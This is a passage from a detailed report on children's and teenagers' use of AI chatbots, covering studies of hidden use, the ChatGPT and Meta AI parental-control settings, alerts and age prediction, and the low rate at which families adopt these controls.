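Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Building AI Literacy at Home*, found the same narrow view among families already interested in AI. In summer 2025 they held online group discussions with 13 Chinese families, each with a child aged 7 to 13 and at least one parent who had used AI tools. Many of the parents thought of AI mainly as help with learning, and the risks they named were mostly risks to learning, such as copying answers or trusting a wrong explanation. One mother compared AI to a private tutor and asked, "Concerns? What concerns could there be?" Her 12-year-old daughter had a learning tablet, a type of device that lets parents follow a child's progress. During the study, the mother discovered that the girl had got around her supervision and used AI on a smartphone to write outlines for school compositions.

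Most of these parents supervised AI by controlling apps, and they knew about some of the gaps. One had banned an app and realised that her child could still search in the browser. Another's daughter liked arguing with the car's voice navigation and could go on for quite a while. A boy whose school and parents had banned AI said that he still got Gemini summaries when he searched on Google. Another boy talked to DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, but his mother found that he was asking it how to beat the boss in a mobile game.

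The children spoke less than their parents in these discussions, and their parents were listening. Xie and colleagues note that only one parent asked, without prompting, what the child thought about being monitored: "Do you want me to see your conversation log with ChatGPT?" Children who hid their chatbot use were unlikely to say so in front of their parents, so the study can show that hidden use happens but not how common it is.

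### What teenagers and parents write when the other isn't there

Berkane and colleagues avoided that problem by comparing what the two groups write on Reddit. They collected more than 3.2 million posts from six parenting forums and two teenage forums, dated January 2023 to mid-July 2026. They removed deleted posts, duplicates and very short posts, then searched the rest for product names and words such as "chatbot", which left 10,780. They then used a language model, GPT-5.4 mini, to select posts that mentioned a companion app or described someone using any chatbot for company, venting, emotional support, roleplay or therapy. This left 1,628 posts, 1,489 from the teenage forums and 139 from the parenting forums.

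The researchers drew up 20 codes, or labels for what a post mentions, based on earlier studies and their own reading of 219 posts. They refined the list on 50 more. A post could have several codes or none. A larger model, GPT-5.4, then coded the whole collection. The researchers checked its work against 100 posts that two people had coded independently and then reconciled.

Berkane and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two coders agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. The model scored 0.85 for sexual or age-inappropriate content as a risk, but only 0.57 for emotional support as a benefit, so the figures for emotional support are less reliable. The researchers expect such errors to partly cancel out when they compare the two groups, because the model coded both with the same instructions.

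| What the post mentions | Teenage forums (1,489 posts) | Parenting forums (139 posts) |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI for emotional support or advice | 31% | 19% |
| Using AI for romance or sex | 25% | 36% |
| Emotional support as a benefit | 27% | 5% |
| Sexual or age-inappropriate content as a risk | 6% | 47% |
| Attachment or dependence as a risk | 19% | 16% |

Berkane and colleagues explain the pattern by what a parent can see from outside the conversation. When a teenager spends three hours a night with a companion chatbot, a parent may notice a light under the door or a tired child at breakfast. This would explain why parents mention dependence almost as often as teenagers do. A sexually explicit message stands out when a parent scrolls through a chat log. When a teenager complains to a chatbot about a fight with a friend, there is no such sign, and the chat looks like any other. On this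 account, emotional support is the use parents are most likely to miss, although teenagers mention it most.

The products people name fit the same explanation. General assistants such as ChatGPT, which many parents know from their own lives, appear in about a fifth of each group's posts. Companion apps appear in 49% of the teenagers' posts and 24% of the parents'. The exception is PolyBuzz, which parents name more often than teenagers do, almost always when describing having just found it on a child's phone. When parents describe how they respond, they mostly mention restricting use (39% of their posts) or supervising it (37%). Only four posts mention using a chatbot together with the child.

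Visibility probably doesn't explain the whole contrast, though. Teenagers mention romantic or sexual use in a quarter of their posts but seldom call it a risk, so much of the gap between 6% and 47% must come from how the two groups judge the same behaviour. Similarly, 27 of the parents' posts mention emotional support as a use, but only seven mention it as a benefit, so some parents had noticed it, or had read about it in the news, and didn't think it was good for the child.

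The parents on these forums also chose when to post. A mother who finds explicit messages on her son's phone has a strong reason to ask strangers what to do, but if she knows that he tells ChatGPT about his quarrels, she may see nothing to ask about. The forums could therefore show the same contrast even if every parent knew about the venting. Berkane and colleagues acknowledge that people come to parenting forums for help, which could inflate the figures for risk.

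The study has only 139 parents' posts, so each one moves a percentage by about 0.7 points. This matters little for the largest contrasts, because even if three times as many parents had mentioned emotional support as a benefit, their share would still be well below the teenagers'. The mismatch between the two groups is a bigger problem. The parents write about children of any age, including toddlers, while the teenagers are identified as such only because they posted in a teenage forum. None of the parents is known to be the parent of any of the teenagers, so the study can't show what a particular parent missed about their own child. A survey that asked a parent and child in each family about the same list of uses could show this, and it would test the visibility account directly.

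### What to ask, what to look for

If Berkane and colleagues are right, parents will usually learn that a child uses a chatbot for emotional support only if the child tells them, so the easiest way to find out is to ask. Amber Childs, a psychologist at the Yale School of Medicine, told CBS News that parents should ask how teenagers use AI, not whether they do, and should be curious instead of just giving warnings. She was most concerned about teenagers who use a chatbot because they have no other source of connection or support.

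Specific questions work better than "Do you use AI?", which some children can't answer accurately. A parent could ask about the uses listed in Pew's online survey of teenagers, such as searching, schoolwork, fun, pictures, casual conversation and advice when something is wrong. It also helps to ask by name about the assistants inside Snapchat, WhatsApp and games. For homework, a tip sheet from Brookings (2026), a Washington research institute, suggests asking which skills the child didn't have to use because AI did the work, and whether those skills are worth practising.

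Children may leave things out when parents ask about their chatbot use, but parents who wait for them to bring it up will miss much more. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025 for *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*. About a fifth had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed. Of these, 63% had told nobody, 28% had told a friend, and 16% had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or doctor. These percentages come from fewer than 200 users, some of them adults, but the survey found no significant difference in disclosure by age.

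Younger children keep bad experiences to themselves too. Among the 9- to 17-year-old chatbot users in Common Sense Media's survey, 17% said a chatbot had shown or told them something that wasn't OK or wasn't meant for their age. Only a third had told a trusted adult about the most recent time. Neither survey shows how many of these young people would have answered honestly if a parent had asked.

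Parents can also watch for late nights, time alone with a device, falling grades and lost interest in friends, and screen-time reports show the hours spent in each app. But parents can't tell the cause from these signs alone. Sewell Setzer's parents saw nearly all of them and found him a therapist, but did not suspect a chatbot. Low hours don't prove that a child is fine either, because a child can ask a chatbot for advice about something serious in five minutes, or use another device.

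Reading the conversations gives the most detail, and Driscoll and colleagues found that parents want to see and moderate chatbot use at that level. A parent with a linked ChatGPT account cannot see the child's chats through it, so the parent would have to read them on the child's device. Children can delete chats first, as one parent on Reddit knew her daughter was doing. Several of the Chinese parents thought that reading everything would damage the relationship, and some checked only for keywords. One mother gave "dating" as an example of a sensitive search term. A keyword check like hers would find subjects she already worries about but miss other problems, such as a child writing every evening that nobody sat with her at lunch.

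A parent who reads whole conversations can still look for the wrong thing. According to Berkane and colleagues, a study by Yu, Mohi and colleagues (2026) found that parents judge risk by single events, such as a mention of suicide or a flirtatious message, while child development experts look for patterns over time. A parent may learn more from a month of unremarkable chats than from one alarming line, but few parents have time to read that much.

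Asking children about school can reveal chatbot use that doesn't happen on the family's devices. Bellwether's *Agency in the Algorithm* opens with a parent, Charlotte, asking her second-grade daughter what her class worked on that day. Charlotte learns that her daughter has been using a chatbot and thinks of it as a friend. Teachers can tell parents what they assign and allow, but they can't see what a pupil does on a personal account.

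A parent can also sit down with the child and ask for a demonstration to find out which chatbot the child uses, whose account it runs on and what the answers look like. Parents who have never used a chatbot will also learn how it differs from a search engine. But as Berkane and colleagues point out, a teenager is unlikely to confide in a companion chatbot while a parent looks on. If Tom's father asked for a demonstration, Tom would probably show him an essay rather than a private conversation.

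## Setting up a child's account and controls

Setting up ChatGPT's parental controls takes only a few minutes if the teenager agrees. OpenAI has expanded the controls considerably since September 2025, and in August 2026 it introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which protects some under-18s even if their parents haven't set anything up. Parents now have to work out which safeguards are already on, which they can switch on, and which need a linked account.

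### Linking the two accounts

The parent and teenager each need their own ChatGPT account. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, a parent using the web opens Settings, selects "Parental controls" and then "Add family member", and enters the teenager's phone number or email address. The teenager gets a link by text or email and has to accept the invitation. A teenager can also start the process by inviting a parent.

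Until the teenager accepts, the parent's screen shows "Invitation sent", which a parent could mistake for confirmation that setup is complete. Invitations can also expire. Sometimes the link opens ChatGPT without offering a way to accept. The teenager then has to sign in on the web to the personal account that matches the invited phone number or email address, and find the pending invitation under "Parental controls".

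The link connects the parent's account to one teenager's account, so it doesn't cover a second account that the teenager may have under another email address. A parent can check which account is open in the app on the teenager's phone.

One parent can link to several teenagers, but each teenager can link to only one parent. Parents who live apart have to decide which of them will choose the settings and receive the alerts, and that parent has to tell the other about them.

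A linked parent still cannot read the teenager's chats, even after an alert, and OpenAI's support staff can't provide a transcript either.

### The settings panel

After the teenager accepts, the parent can select the teenager's name to see the settings below. Two of them concern ChatGPT Work, the part of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks by running code and visiting websites.

| Setting | What it does | At the start | A reason to change it |
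|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce sensitive content | Makes ChatGPT more cautious about gore, dangerous challenges, extreme beauty ideals, and sexual, romantic or violent roleplay | On | It gets in the way of an older teenager's schoolwork |
| Quiet hours | Blocks ChatGPT at set times | Off | The teenager uses it late at night |
| Study mode | Starts new chats with guided steps and questions | Off | The teenager mostly copies answers |
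| Study hours | Does the same, but only at set times | Off | Homework happens at regular times |
| Reference saved memories | Lets ChatGPT use what it has saved about the teenager in its replies | On where available | The teenager treats it as a friend |
| Voice mode | Allows spoken conversations | On | Spoken chats are replacing human company |
| Image generation | Lets the teenager create and edit images | On | The teenager might alter pictures of classmates |
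| Improve the model for everyone | Lets OpenAI use the chats to improve its models | On | Privacy |
| Health | Lets the teenager connect health data | On where available | The family doesn't want to share medical information |
| Codex network access | Lets code run by ChatGPT Work connect to websites and other online services | On | The teenager has no programming project that needs it |
| Cloud browser | Lets ChatGPT Work visit public websites | On | The teenager has no task that needs it |

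Nearly every feature is on by default, while the limits on when or how the teenager uses ChatGPT are off, except for the sensitive-content setting. ChatGPT for Teens now turns that setting on even for teenagers without a linked parent, so a parent who links the accounts without changing any settings adds little beyond alerts.

The model training setting is the easiest to decide on, because turning it off keeps the teenager's chats out of OpenAI's training data without removing any feature the teenager uses.

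Quiet hours are the only setting that stops the teenager from using ChatGPT altogether. A parent can set more than one block of quiet hours, such as school hours and nights, and the teenager can't change them while the accounts are linked. Quiet hours don't stop the teenager from using other chatbots.

During study hours, new chats start in study mode, but a teenager can leave it. The schedule doesn't apply to chats in projects or in GPTs, which are customised versions of ChatGPT. *ChatGPT for Teens*, an assessment by Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, which tests AI products, reports that ChatGPT puts "@study" in front of the teenager's message, and that a teenager who deletes it gets the ordinary chatbot for the rest of that chat. Study mode can also offer a button marked "Show me the answer". Study hours can still help a teenager who wants to learn and needs a nudge, but probably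 not one who is rushing to finish an essay before a deadline.

With memory turned on, a chatbot can remember what a pupil finds hard in algebra, which may make it a better tutor. But AI companions also remember personal details, so a parent worried about emotional dependence has a reason to turn memory off, even if the teenager's marks are improving.

Whether to allow voice chats is less clear-cut. They may help a teenager who finds reading or typing difficult. However, OpenAI's system for ending a conversation or suspending an account over a concern about violence doesn't cover voice chats, so parents won't be told about such concerns in those chats either.

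ChatGPT Work has separate switches for Codex network access and the cloud browser, and turning off one doesn't turn off the other. Neither affects ordinary web search, which has no switch in the panel, so parents can't use these settings to keep ChatGPT off the web.

The Health setting covers connected data, such as records from Apple Health. When a parent turns it off, OpenAI deletes the synced data, but the teenager can still ask ChatGPT about health.

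Parents can turn off the sensitive-content setting, and a 17-year-old writing a story about trench warfare might ask them to. Turning it off leaves the other teen protections in place. OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT* warns that the setting makes unsuitable answers less likely but does not rule them out.

Some changes apply only to new conversations. A teenager who has confided in the same chat for months could therefore continue it under the old settings after a parent has tightened the controls. Parents may want to ask the teenager to start a new chat once the new settings are in place.

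### When OpenAI is meant to alert a parent

Alerts are on from the start for linked accounts, although OpenAI's system can take a few hours after linking before it can send any. OpenAI has widened the grounds for an alert twice since the launch, and they are now as follows:

- Trained reviewers identify a serious concern about self-harm.
- Trained reviewers identify behaviour that may be associated with disordered eating. This covers ordinary chats but not ChatGPT Work or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.
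- OpenAI permanently closes the teenager's account over conversations about acts of violence.

OpenAI is also gradually introducing alerts for when ChatGPT ends a conversation or temporarily suspends the account over a serious concern about violence. In a July 2026 update to its original announcement, OpenAI said it doesn't intend these alerts to cover fiction, gaming, discussion of news or politics, general anger or abstract questions.

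The company aims to send an alert within an hour, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute. The alert briefly describes the type of concern and may suggest sources of help, but it includes none of the conversation. The alerts that the institute's testers received also didn't include the time of the conversation, so a parent may not know whether it happened ten minutes ago or the night before.

The conditions for an alert don't include loneliness, bullying, drug use or a romantic attachment to the chatbot. Even on the subjects they do include, the absence of an alert doesn't prove that a child is safe, because OpenAI says the system may miss concerns and the institute's tests suggest that it often does.

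### Unlinking, and turning 18

Once the parent or the teenager unlinks the accounts, the parent can no longer change settings or receive alerts, and any block on the Health feature ends. But unlinking doesn't give the teenager the adult version of ChatGPT. The sensitive-content setting stays on, and the teenager can't switch it off, as long as OpenAI treats the account as a teenager's.

The link also ends when OpenAI's system classifies the account holder as 18. OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* describes a gradual rollout of automatic transfers to the adult version. OpenAI notifies the account holder about a week beforehand and also notifies a linked parent.

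If the system mistakes a 16-year-old for an adult, the parent cannot correct it. Only the teenager can go through the age check, and a teenager who wants the adult version has a reason not to. Even if the teenager corrects the mistake after the account has changed, the family may have to link the accounts again. A notice about turning 18 may be the parents' only warning that the controls are about to end, so it is worth reading as soon as it arrives.

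### What teenagers get without a linked parent

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company automatically places users in it if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18. The Youth AI Safety Institute describes it as a collection of settings, model instructions, classifiers (programs that sort content into categories) and interface features that ChatGPT turns on for these accounts. ChatGPT for Teens has no separate app or model.

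The main change to ChatGPT's answers is a stricter content setting that the teenager can't turn off. Under OpenAI's rules for users under 18, ChatGPT should not engage in sexual or romantic roleplay, use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. Teenagers also get reminders to take breaks and, before some image uploads, a warning to check for private or sensitive content.

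ChatGPT may suggest study mode when a teenager seems to be trying to avoid a homework assignment. Teenagers can also schedule their own study hours.

Teenagers' accounts also differ from adults' outside the conversation. OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections* states that teenagers currently see no ads on any plan, while adults on the cheaper plans may. In Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, safe search is on by default for teenagers and hides explicit links.

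If Tom, whose father never linked an account, gave his true age when he signed up, he now has the same content setting and the same rules about romance and dependence as Nora. WCCB Charlotte's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* reports that the company aims to make the service safe "even if you don't use parental controls".

But Tom can still use ChatGPT at two in the morning unless he sets quiet hours himself, and OpenAI can use his chats to improve its models unless he turns that setting off. If he writes that he wants to hurt himself, ChatGPT is supposed to encourage him to seek help, but his father won't receive an alert. OpenAI now applies the content safeguards by default but has left the alerts opt-in. In a crisis, Tom still depends on the chatbot's answer and his own willingness to tell someone, as he did in 2025.

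School accounts may work differently. According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT for Teens*, the product is available only on free and paid personal plans. On a school workspace account, the administrator may control the sensitive-content setting, so a parent would have to ask the school what it has chosen.

### How ChatGPT decides who is under 18

These defaults depend on OpenAI recognising that a user is a teenager. Because some children give a false age, OpenAI also began using age prediction in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the system uses the age of the account, the times of day when the user is active, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics of conversation. The system can place an account in ChatGPT for Teens even if its owner entered an adult's date of birth,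 and it can revise its estimate later.

OpenAI says it defaults to the safer experience when it is not confident of someone's age or has incomplete information. This should cover more teenagers, but it will also restrict more adults. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported complaints from adults placed under teen restrictions.

An adult in this position can correct the error through Persona, an outside age-checking company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a photograph of a government identity document, or both. It deletes the images within seven days and passes OpenAI a date of birth or an estimated age, but not the images. Some adults object to handing over a selfie or a passport to get back a service they already had. This is a real drawback of the system, and it gives OpenAI a reason not to set the threshold too cautiously.

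OpenAI's descriptions of the system give no error rate, and the only figure is secondhand. In March 2026, The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* cited a Wall Street Journal report that the system had at times misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. The same article said about 100 million under-18s used ChatGPT each week. If the 12% applied to all of them, the system would have treated around 12 million minors as adults in a given week. OpenAI may well have improved the system since then, and the figure doesn't show how many adults were wrongly treated as teenagers.

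A false age remains a serious weakness because parents can't count on the system to correct it. The Youth AI Safety Institute created accounts with a stated age of 19 and used them over many days in late summer 2026. None switched to ChatGPT for Teens, even when the testers wrote that they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. A real 13-year-old might eventually trigger a switch, because the system looks for habits that adult testers' new accounts may not show, such as activity after school over several months.

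Parents can, however, check the "Age" setting, under "Account" in Settings, to see whether ChatGPT treats the user as under 18 or as 18 or older. Users can't edit their date of birth there. Accounts already classified as adult also don't show the "Verify age" option, because OpenAI designed it mainly for adults mistaken for teenagers. If a 14-year-old's account shows "18 or older", the parent can contact OpenAI support, or the teenager can open a new account with the true birth date and stop using the old one.

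OpenAI's age prediction does not cover two kinds of use. It relies on signals attached to an account, so it cannot work when a child uses ChatGPT without logging in, and a parent's settings don't apply then either. It also stops checking an account once the owner has proved their age, so it won't detect a child who borrows a verified parent's phone and uses the parent's account.

### Controls for Meta AI

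Meta's controls give parents more regular information than OpenAI's do, although parents still can't read the conversations. A parent who supervises a teenager's account can see up to ten topics the teenager has asked Meta AI about in the past seven days, listed in Meta's Family Center. The teenager can see the same list.

The topics shown to parents are very broad. In an example from Meta's help page, a teenager asks how to comfort a friend whose siblings ignore him, and the parent sees "Relationships", a category that also covers couples, self-identity and interactions with AI. "Health and Well-being" covers physical health, emotional health, and substance use and recovery, and the parent sees all these subtopics listed whichever one the teenager asked about. A parent could easily mistake a question about a sprained ankle for one about drugs, or fail to realize that the teenager asked about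 depression. Very short messages may produce no topic.

Meta suggests that parents look at the list with their teenager and use it to start a conversation. That seems the best use for it, since parents can't learn much from the list alone.

Before October 2026, parents could see the topics of their teenagers' AI chats only through supervision on Instagram and Messenger. That month, Meta extended supervision to its separate Meta AI app, where parents also see topics but not conversations (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*). The change applies worldwide and lets parents restrict what teenagers do in the app, according to *Meta Expands AI Parental Supervision Tools Amid Mounting Safety Concerns* (MediaPost, 2026).

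Alerts came later. In April, Meta said in *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026) that it was developing alerts for when a teenager tries to discuss suicide or self-harm with Meta AI. It formally announced them in July, as ABC News reported in *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide* (2026). At the end of October, Bell reported in *Meta will now alert parents if teens 'repeatedly' search for self-harm content* (2026) that Meta would notify parents about conversations with Meta AI as well as repeated searches on Facebook.

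| | ChatGPT | Meta AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ages that the teen settings cover | 13 to 17 | Under 18 |
| Who has to act before a parent can supervise | Parent and teenager; one invites and the other accepts | A parent has to have supervision in place for the teenager's account |
| What the parent sees of ordinary use | Nothing | Up to ten broad topics from the past seven days |
| What leads to an alert | Self-harm, disordered eating, and account closure over violence | Conversations about suicide or self-harm |
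| Limits on time | Quiet hours | Daily limits and scheduled breaks on Meta's social apps |
| What applies without a parent | Stricter content, no romantic or sexual roleplay, break reminders | No chats with AI characters; no engagement on suicide, eating disorders, romance or sex |

Parental supervision can turn Meta's time settings from reminders into enforced limits. By default, teenagers on Facebook are reminded to close the app after an hour's use in a day, and again between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m., when the app also mutes notifications. They can ignore both reminders. A supervising parent can set a daily limit after which the app will not open.

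### Switches on phones, tablets and speakers

A 12-year-old is too young for a linked ChatGPT account, so parents have to rely mainly on device controls such as Google's Family Link, Microsoft Family Safety and Apple's Screen Time. Blocking the chatbot may be enough at that age, but it works poorly if the child needs the chatbot for school, because the parent then has to allow either everything or nothing.

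These switches can also cover less than their names suggest. Apple's ChatGPT extension, for example, is separate from the ChatGPT app. The surest way to check a changed setting is to try opening the chatbot on the child's device in every way the child might.

For any of these products, or for a smart speaker such as Alexa, parents should check the company's help pages for the minimum age, whether they can see what their child asks, and what the child gets by default. Companies change these often, as OpenAI and Meta both did in the second half of 2026, so a guide from the previous year may be out of date.

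### A set-up for a 14-year-old

Leila is 14. She has Instagram and uses ChatGPT for homework, and sometimes in bed when she can't sleep. Her parents live apart, and her mother is going to set up the controls. The table shows one reasonable way to do it, and the right-hand column lists what the software will not do.

| What Leila's mother sets up | What happens automatically afterwards | What still depends on her |
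|---|---|---|
| She asks Leila to open the "Age" setting, which shows "under 18" | ChatGPT for Teens stays on | Asking whether Leila has another account |
| She sends an invitation, and Leila accepts it | Her mother can manage Leila's settings | Getting Leila's agreement, and sending a new invitation if Leila unlinks |
| She checks that her phone number and email address are right for alerts | OpenAI can contact her if its reviewers see a serious concern | Reading the alert promptly, telling Leila's father and talking to Leila |
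| She leaves "Reduce sensitive content" on and turns model training off | Leila can't change either setting while the accounts are linked | Hearing from Leila about answers that were upsetting anyway |
| She sets quiet hours from 9.30 p.m. to 7 a.m. | ChatGPT doesn't open on Leila's account at night | Finding out why Leila can't sleep, and whether she has moved to another chatbot |
| She sets study hours from 4 to 6 p.m. | New chats start with guided help | Looking at the homework, since Leila can leave study mode |
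| She turns off Health, Codex network access and the cloud browser | ChatGPT can't use those features on Leila's account | Turning one back on when Leila has a good use for it |
| She sets up supervision on Instagram | She can see Leila's topics with Meta AI | Opening the list, and asking about it without jumping to conclusions |

Parents have to judge for themselves whether to allow memory, voice and images. Leila's mother might leave all three on for now and turn memory off if Leila starts to describe ChatGPT as someone who understands her. She should explain the settings before sending the invitation, because Leila has to accept it and can undo that at any time. Leila may well refuse if she thinks her mother wants to read her private conversations, and her mother can truthfully tell her that the controls don't allow that.

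They should also agree on what will happen if an alert arrives. Leila's mother will learn from it roughly what kind of danger OpenAI's reviewers saw, but not what Leila wrote, so she will have to ask. That will be easier if Leila already knows that her mother will talk with her first and won't simply take the phone away.

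## Counting the families who use the controls and the children who avoid them

Few parents do as much as Leila's mother, at least on the services that have disclosed figures. In early 2024, fewer than 1% of the minors on Discord and Snapchat had a parent using the companies' monitoring tools. Yet about three-quarters of British parents say they use some kind of control. These figures can both be right, because the British one includes almost any setting on any device, not just linked accounts on a single app.

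### What the companies have disclosed

The Discord and Snapchat figures come from written answers that the companies gave US senators after a hearing on child safety in January 2024. NBC News' *Fewer than 1% of parents use social media tools* reports that 15,000 parents had connected to 15,500 children's accounts on Discord, equal to roughly 0.6% of its about 2.7 million monthly users under 18 in the United States. On Snapchat, 200,000 parents had linked to 400,000 teenagers, equal to roughly 0.7% of the 60 million under-18s who used the app daily worldwide.

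The true rates were probably a little lower. Discord's linked accounts may include children outside the United States, who aren't counted in the 2.7 million, and Snapchat's 60 million excludes teenagers who don't open the app every day. Discord's rate may also have been low because its Family Center was less than a year old. Snapchat's figure is the most relevant to chatbots, because its Family Center also lets parents decide whether a child can talk to My AI, the assistant built into the app. Over 99% of the minors who used Snapchat daily had no parent who could make that decision through Family Center.

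Meta and TikTok gave the senators no detailed figures. The usual number for Instagram comes from a Washington Post report, quoted by Social Media Today, which cited anonymous sources as saying that fewer than 10% of teenagers had turned on parental supervision by the end of 2022. According to the same report, as cited in ITP Live's *Fewer than 10% of parents have activated parental controls on social media*, only a single-digit percentage of the parents who had supervision had changed any of their child's settings. If both numbers are right, fewer than one Instagram teenager in a hundred had settings that a parent had adjusted. Meta has since said that "millions of parents and teens" use its safety tools, according to TribLive. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many do not use them, and it combines supervising parents with teenagers who use the tools on their own.

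There is no public figure for ChatGPT. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, Torney and Radesky's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* listed the number of linked accounts among the things outsiders didn't know. Google and Meta don't appear to have published a count for Gemini or Meta AI either. The lack of data extends beyond chatbots. LSE's *More work needed for regulation to drive systemic change* reports that user tools such as parental controls were the biggest area of change at Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat between 2024 and 2026, and that there is little independently audited evidence of how many people use them.

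Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether ChatGPT's rate is higher than Snapchat's was. It could be, since the Raine case brought ChatGPT's controls a lot of publicity and many parents already have an account.

### Why parents report so much more

In a 2025 survey by the Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI), a nonprofit, 47% of parents said they used screen-time controls on smartphones, according to the California State Assembly. Ofcom (2025) asked British parents in 2024 about seven kinds of tool, from broadband filters to Google's SafeSearch. Of these parents, 93% had heard of at least one tool and 76% used at least one.

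| Group | Date | Share using the control |
|---|---|---|
| Discord users under 18 in the US, with a linked parent | Early 2024 | About 0.6% |
| Daily Snapchat users under 18, with a linked parent | Early 2024 | About 0.7% |
| Instagram teenagers with supervision turned on | End of 2022 | Under 10% |
| US parents, screen-time controls on a smartphone | 2025 | 47% |
| US parents, controls on a computer | 2025 | 46% |
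| US parents, controls on a games console | 2025 | 35% |
| UK parents of 3- to 17-year-olds, controls built into a device | 2024 | 37% |
| UK parents of 3- to 17-year-olds, any of seven tools | 2024 | 76% |
| UK parents of 13- to 17-year-olds, any of seven tools | 2024 | 62% |

Part of the difference is real, because a parent can set a limit on a phone once, often on the day the child gets it, and the limit then applies to many apps. Supervision inside an app usually needs the teenager's agreement, and the parent has to set it up separately for each app.

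The rest of the difference comes from what each figure counts. Ofcom's 76% includes a father who turned on SafeSearch in 2021 and hasn't thought about it since, while the companies count accounts that are linked now. Ofcom's figure also includes parents of three-year-olds, who accept controls more readily than teenagers do. Discord and Snapchat set a minimum age of 13.

Surveys of parents probably also overstate use, because they rely on parents' own reports and most parents know which answer sounds responsible. Some will have set a control on a phone that the child has since replaced. Companies can't count children as minors if they signed up as adults, so the true share of minors with a linked parent is even lower than the companies report.

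Fewer parents report using controls when they are asked about particular restrictions, even among those with the most reason to act. In the 2023 American Family Survey, 36% of parents who worried about the time their children spent online said they limited it. Of those who worried about inappropriate content, 28% said they restricted content, and of those who worried about online predators, 26% said they restricted whom their children could be in contact with (Church News, 2023).

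Use of digital parental controls also varies by country, from about 11% in Lithuania to around a third in Poland, Norway and Spain, according to a survey of European parents of 9- to 16-year-olds cited in *Preteens social media use* (Rose and Middling, 2025).

### Forty apps, one parent

If a parent needed ten minutes for each of the 40 apps that an average American teenager uses, setting up the controls would take nearly seven hours per child. Many of the 40 will be calculators or weather apps that need no controls, but the parent still has to find out which ones.

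Ten minutes may also be too low an estimate. The California State Assembly quotes a reviewer of children's apps who found the parental settings on most social media "buried or hard to use". It also quotes Jean Twenge, a psychologist who studies teenagers and technology, calling the setup of the controls on a Mac "a day-long exercise in frustration".

The tools don't share information either. A conversation that starts in a game can move to Discord and then to Instagram messages, and a parent with all three linked would see a separate fragment in each. The same is true when a child asks ChatGPT about homework, asks Snapchat's assistant about a sore throat and chats with a Roblox character.

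Mostafavi's *A third of children ages 7-9 use social media apps* describes a 2021 poll by the University of Michigan's children's hospital, in which two in five parents said that monitoring their children's social media was too time-consuming. Parents also have to repeat this work as companies change their settings and children change their apps.

### The families left out

The California State Assembly says that differences in parents' money, education and access to people who can help affect whether they adopt controls, and that parents with more of these resources can better use the most effective strategies. It cites a 2023 study by Pengfei Zhao, Natalie Bazarova and Natercia Valle, who called these disparities "digital parenting divides".

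British figures suggest that the divide is partly in how parents supervise. Ofcom grouped households by the main earner's occupation. Among parents whose child had a phone, 53% in the higher group had rules about when the child could use it, against 40% in the lower group. But 49% of parents in the lower group talked to their child about online safety at least every few weeks, against 42% in the higher group. Counting linked accounts would miss these conversations, although talking doesn't give parents alerts from OpenAI.

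Some obstacles are obvious without a survey. A parent who reads little English has to understand switches with names like "Codex network access". A mother who works nights in a warehouse may have her phone in a locker when an alert arrives, and she isn't home to stop her son from picking up another device when quiet hours begin.

Children with additional needs, such as a disability or special educational needs, may need more of their parents' attention online. Internet Matters (2026) reports that 79% of these children in Britain had experienced at least one kind of online harm, compared with 63% of other children. It wants the government to strengthen practical support for their families. It also notes that these children report getting the most out of being online. Keeping them offline would therefore deprive them of more than it would other children.

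Parental controls designed around one permanent parent are a poor fit for children in care. A foster child who moves to a new home needs their ChatGPT account linked to a new adult's, and in a children's home the adult on duty changes every shift. It is hard to say how many of these children have a linked adult. BMG Research's *Children’s circumvention behaviours online* (2026), a survey for the British government, looked separately at children with special needs and those in financially vulnerable households, but did not include children in care among its key groups.

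Some teenagers are in danger from a parent. An alert about self-harm goes to the linked adult even if the teenager was writing about that adult's violence. The teenager can unlink the account, which weakens the controls in most homes but offers protection in this one. However, the parent gets a notice and may punish the teenager for unlinking. The California State Assembly adds that monitoring can be especially hard on LGBTQ+ teenagers who rely on support they find online. Low adoption of the controls is good for families like these.

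Surveys tend to miss such children. BMG Research, for example, reached most of its sample through a parent, who answered first and then handed the device to the child. A child who is afraid of that parent is unlikely to be in the sample, or to answer candidly if they are.

### How protection lapses

A linked account does not protect a child who gave a false age, opens a second account, uses the chatbot without logging in, moves to another app or unlinks the account. Some of this is deliberate evasion, but a teenager who tries a classmate's favourite chatbot may not be thinking about parental controls.

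| How protection lapses | Best figure for how often | What the figure leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| False age | 33% of British 8- to 17-year-olds online had ever given one to get into an app or site (2024) | How many did it for a chatbot |
| Second account | 23% of British 8- to 17-year-olds with several social media profiles kept one just for family (2024) | Whether they were hiding anything |
| Use without logging in | No published figure | How many children do it |
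| Another service | 53% of British 11- to 17-year-olds had picked a service because it had no age check or an easy one (2026) | How many were leaving a supervised account |
| Unlinking | No published figure | How often teenagers do it, and whether parents link again |

Ofcom's figure for false ages had fallen from 40% a year earlier, though not among 13- to 15-year-olds. The fall may partly reflect children becoming less willing to admit giving a false age. Children may also have second accounts for reasons other than avoiding supervision. A girl might keep a family profile so that her grandmother can see her holiday pictures, for example. Since 56% of the children with any profile had more than one, those with a profile just for family made up about 13% of all children with a profile.

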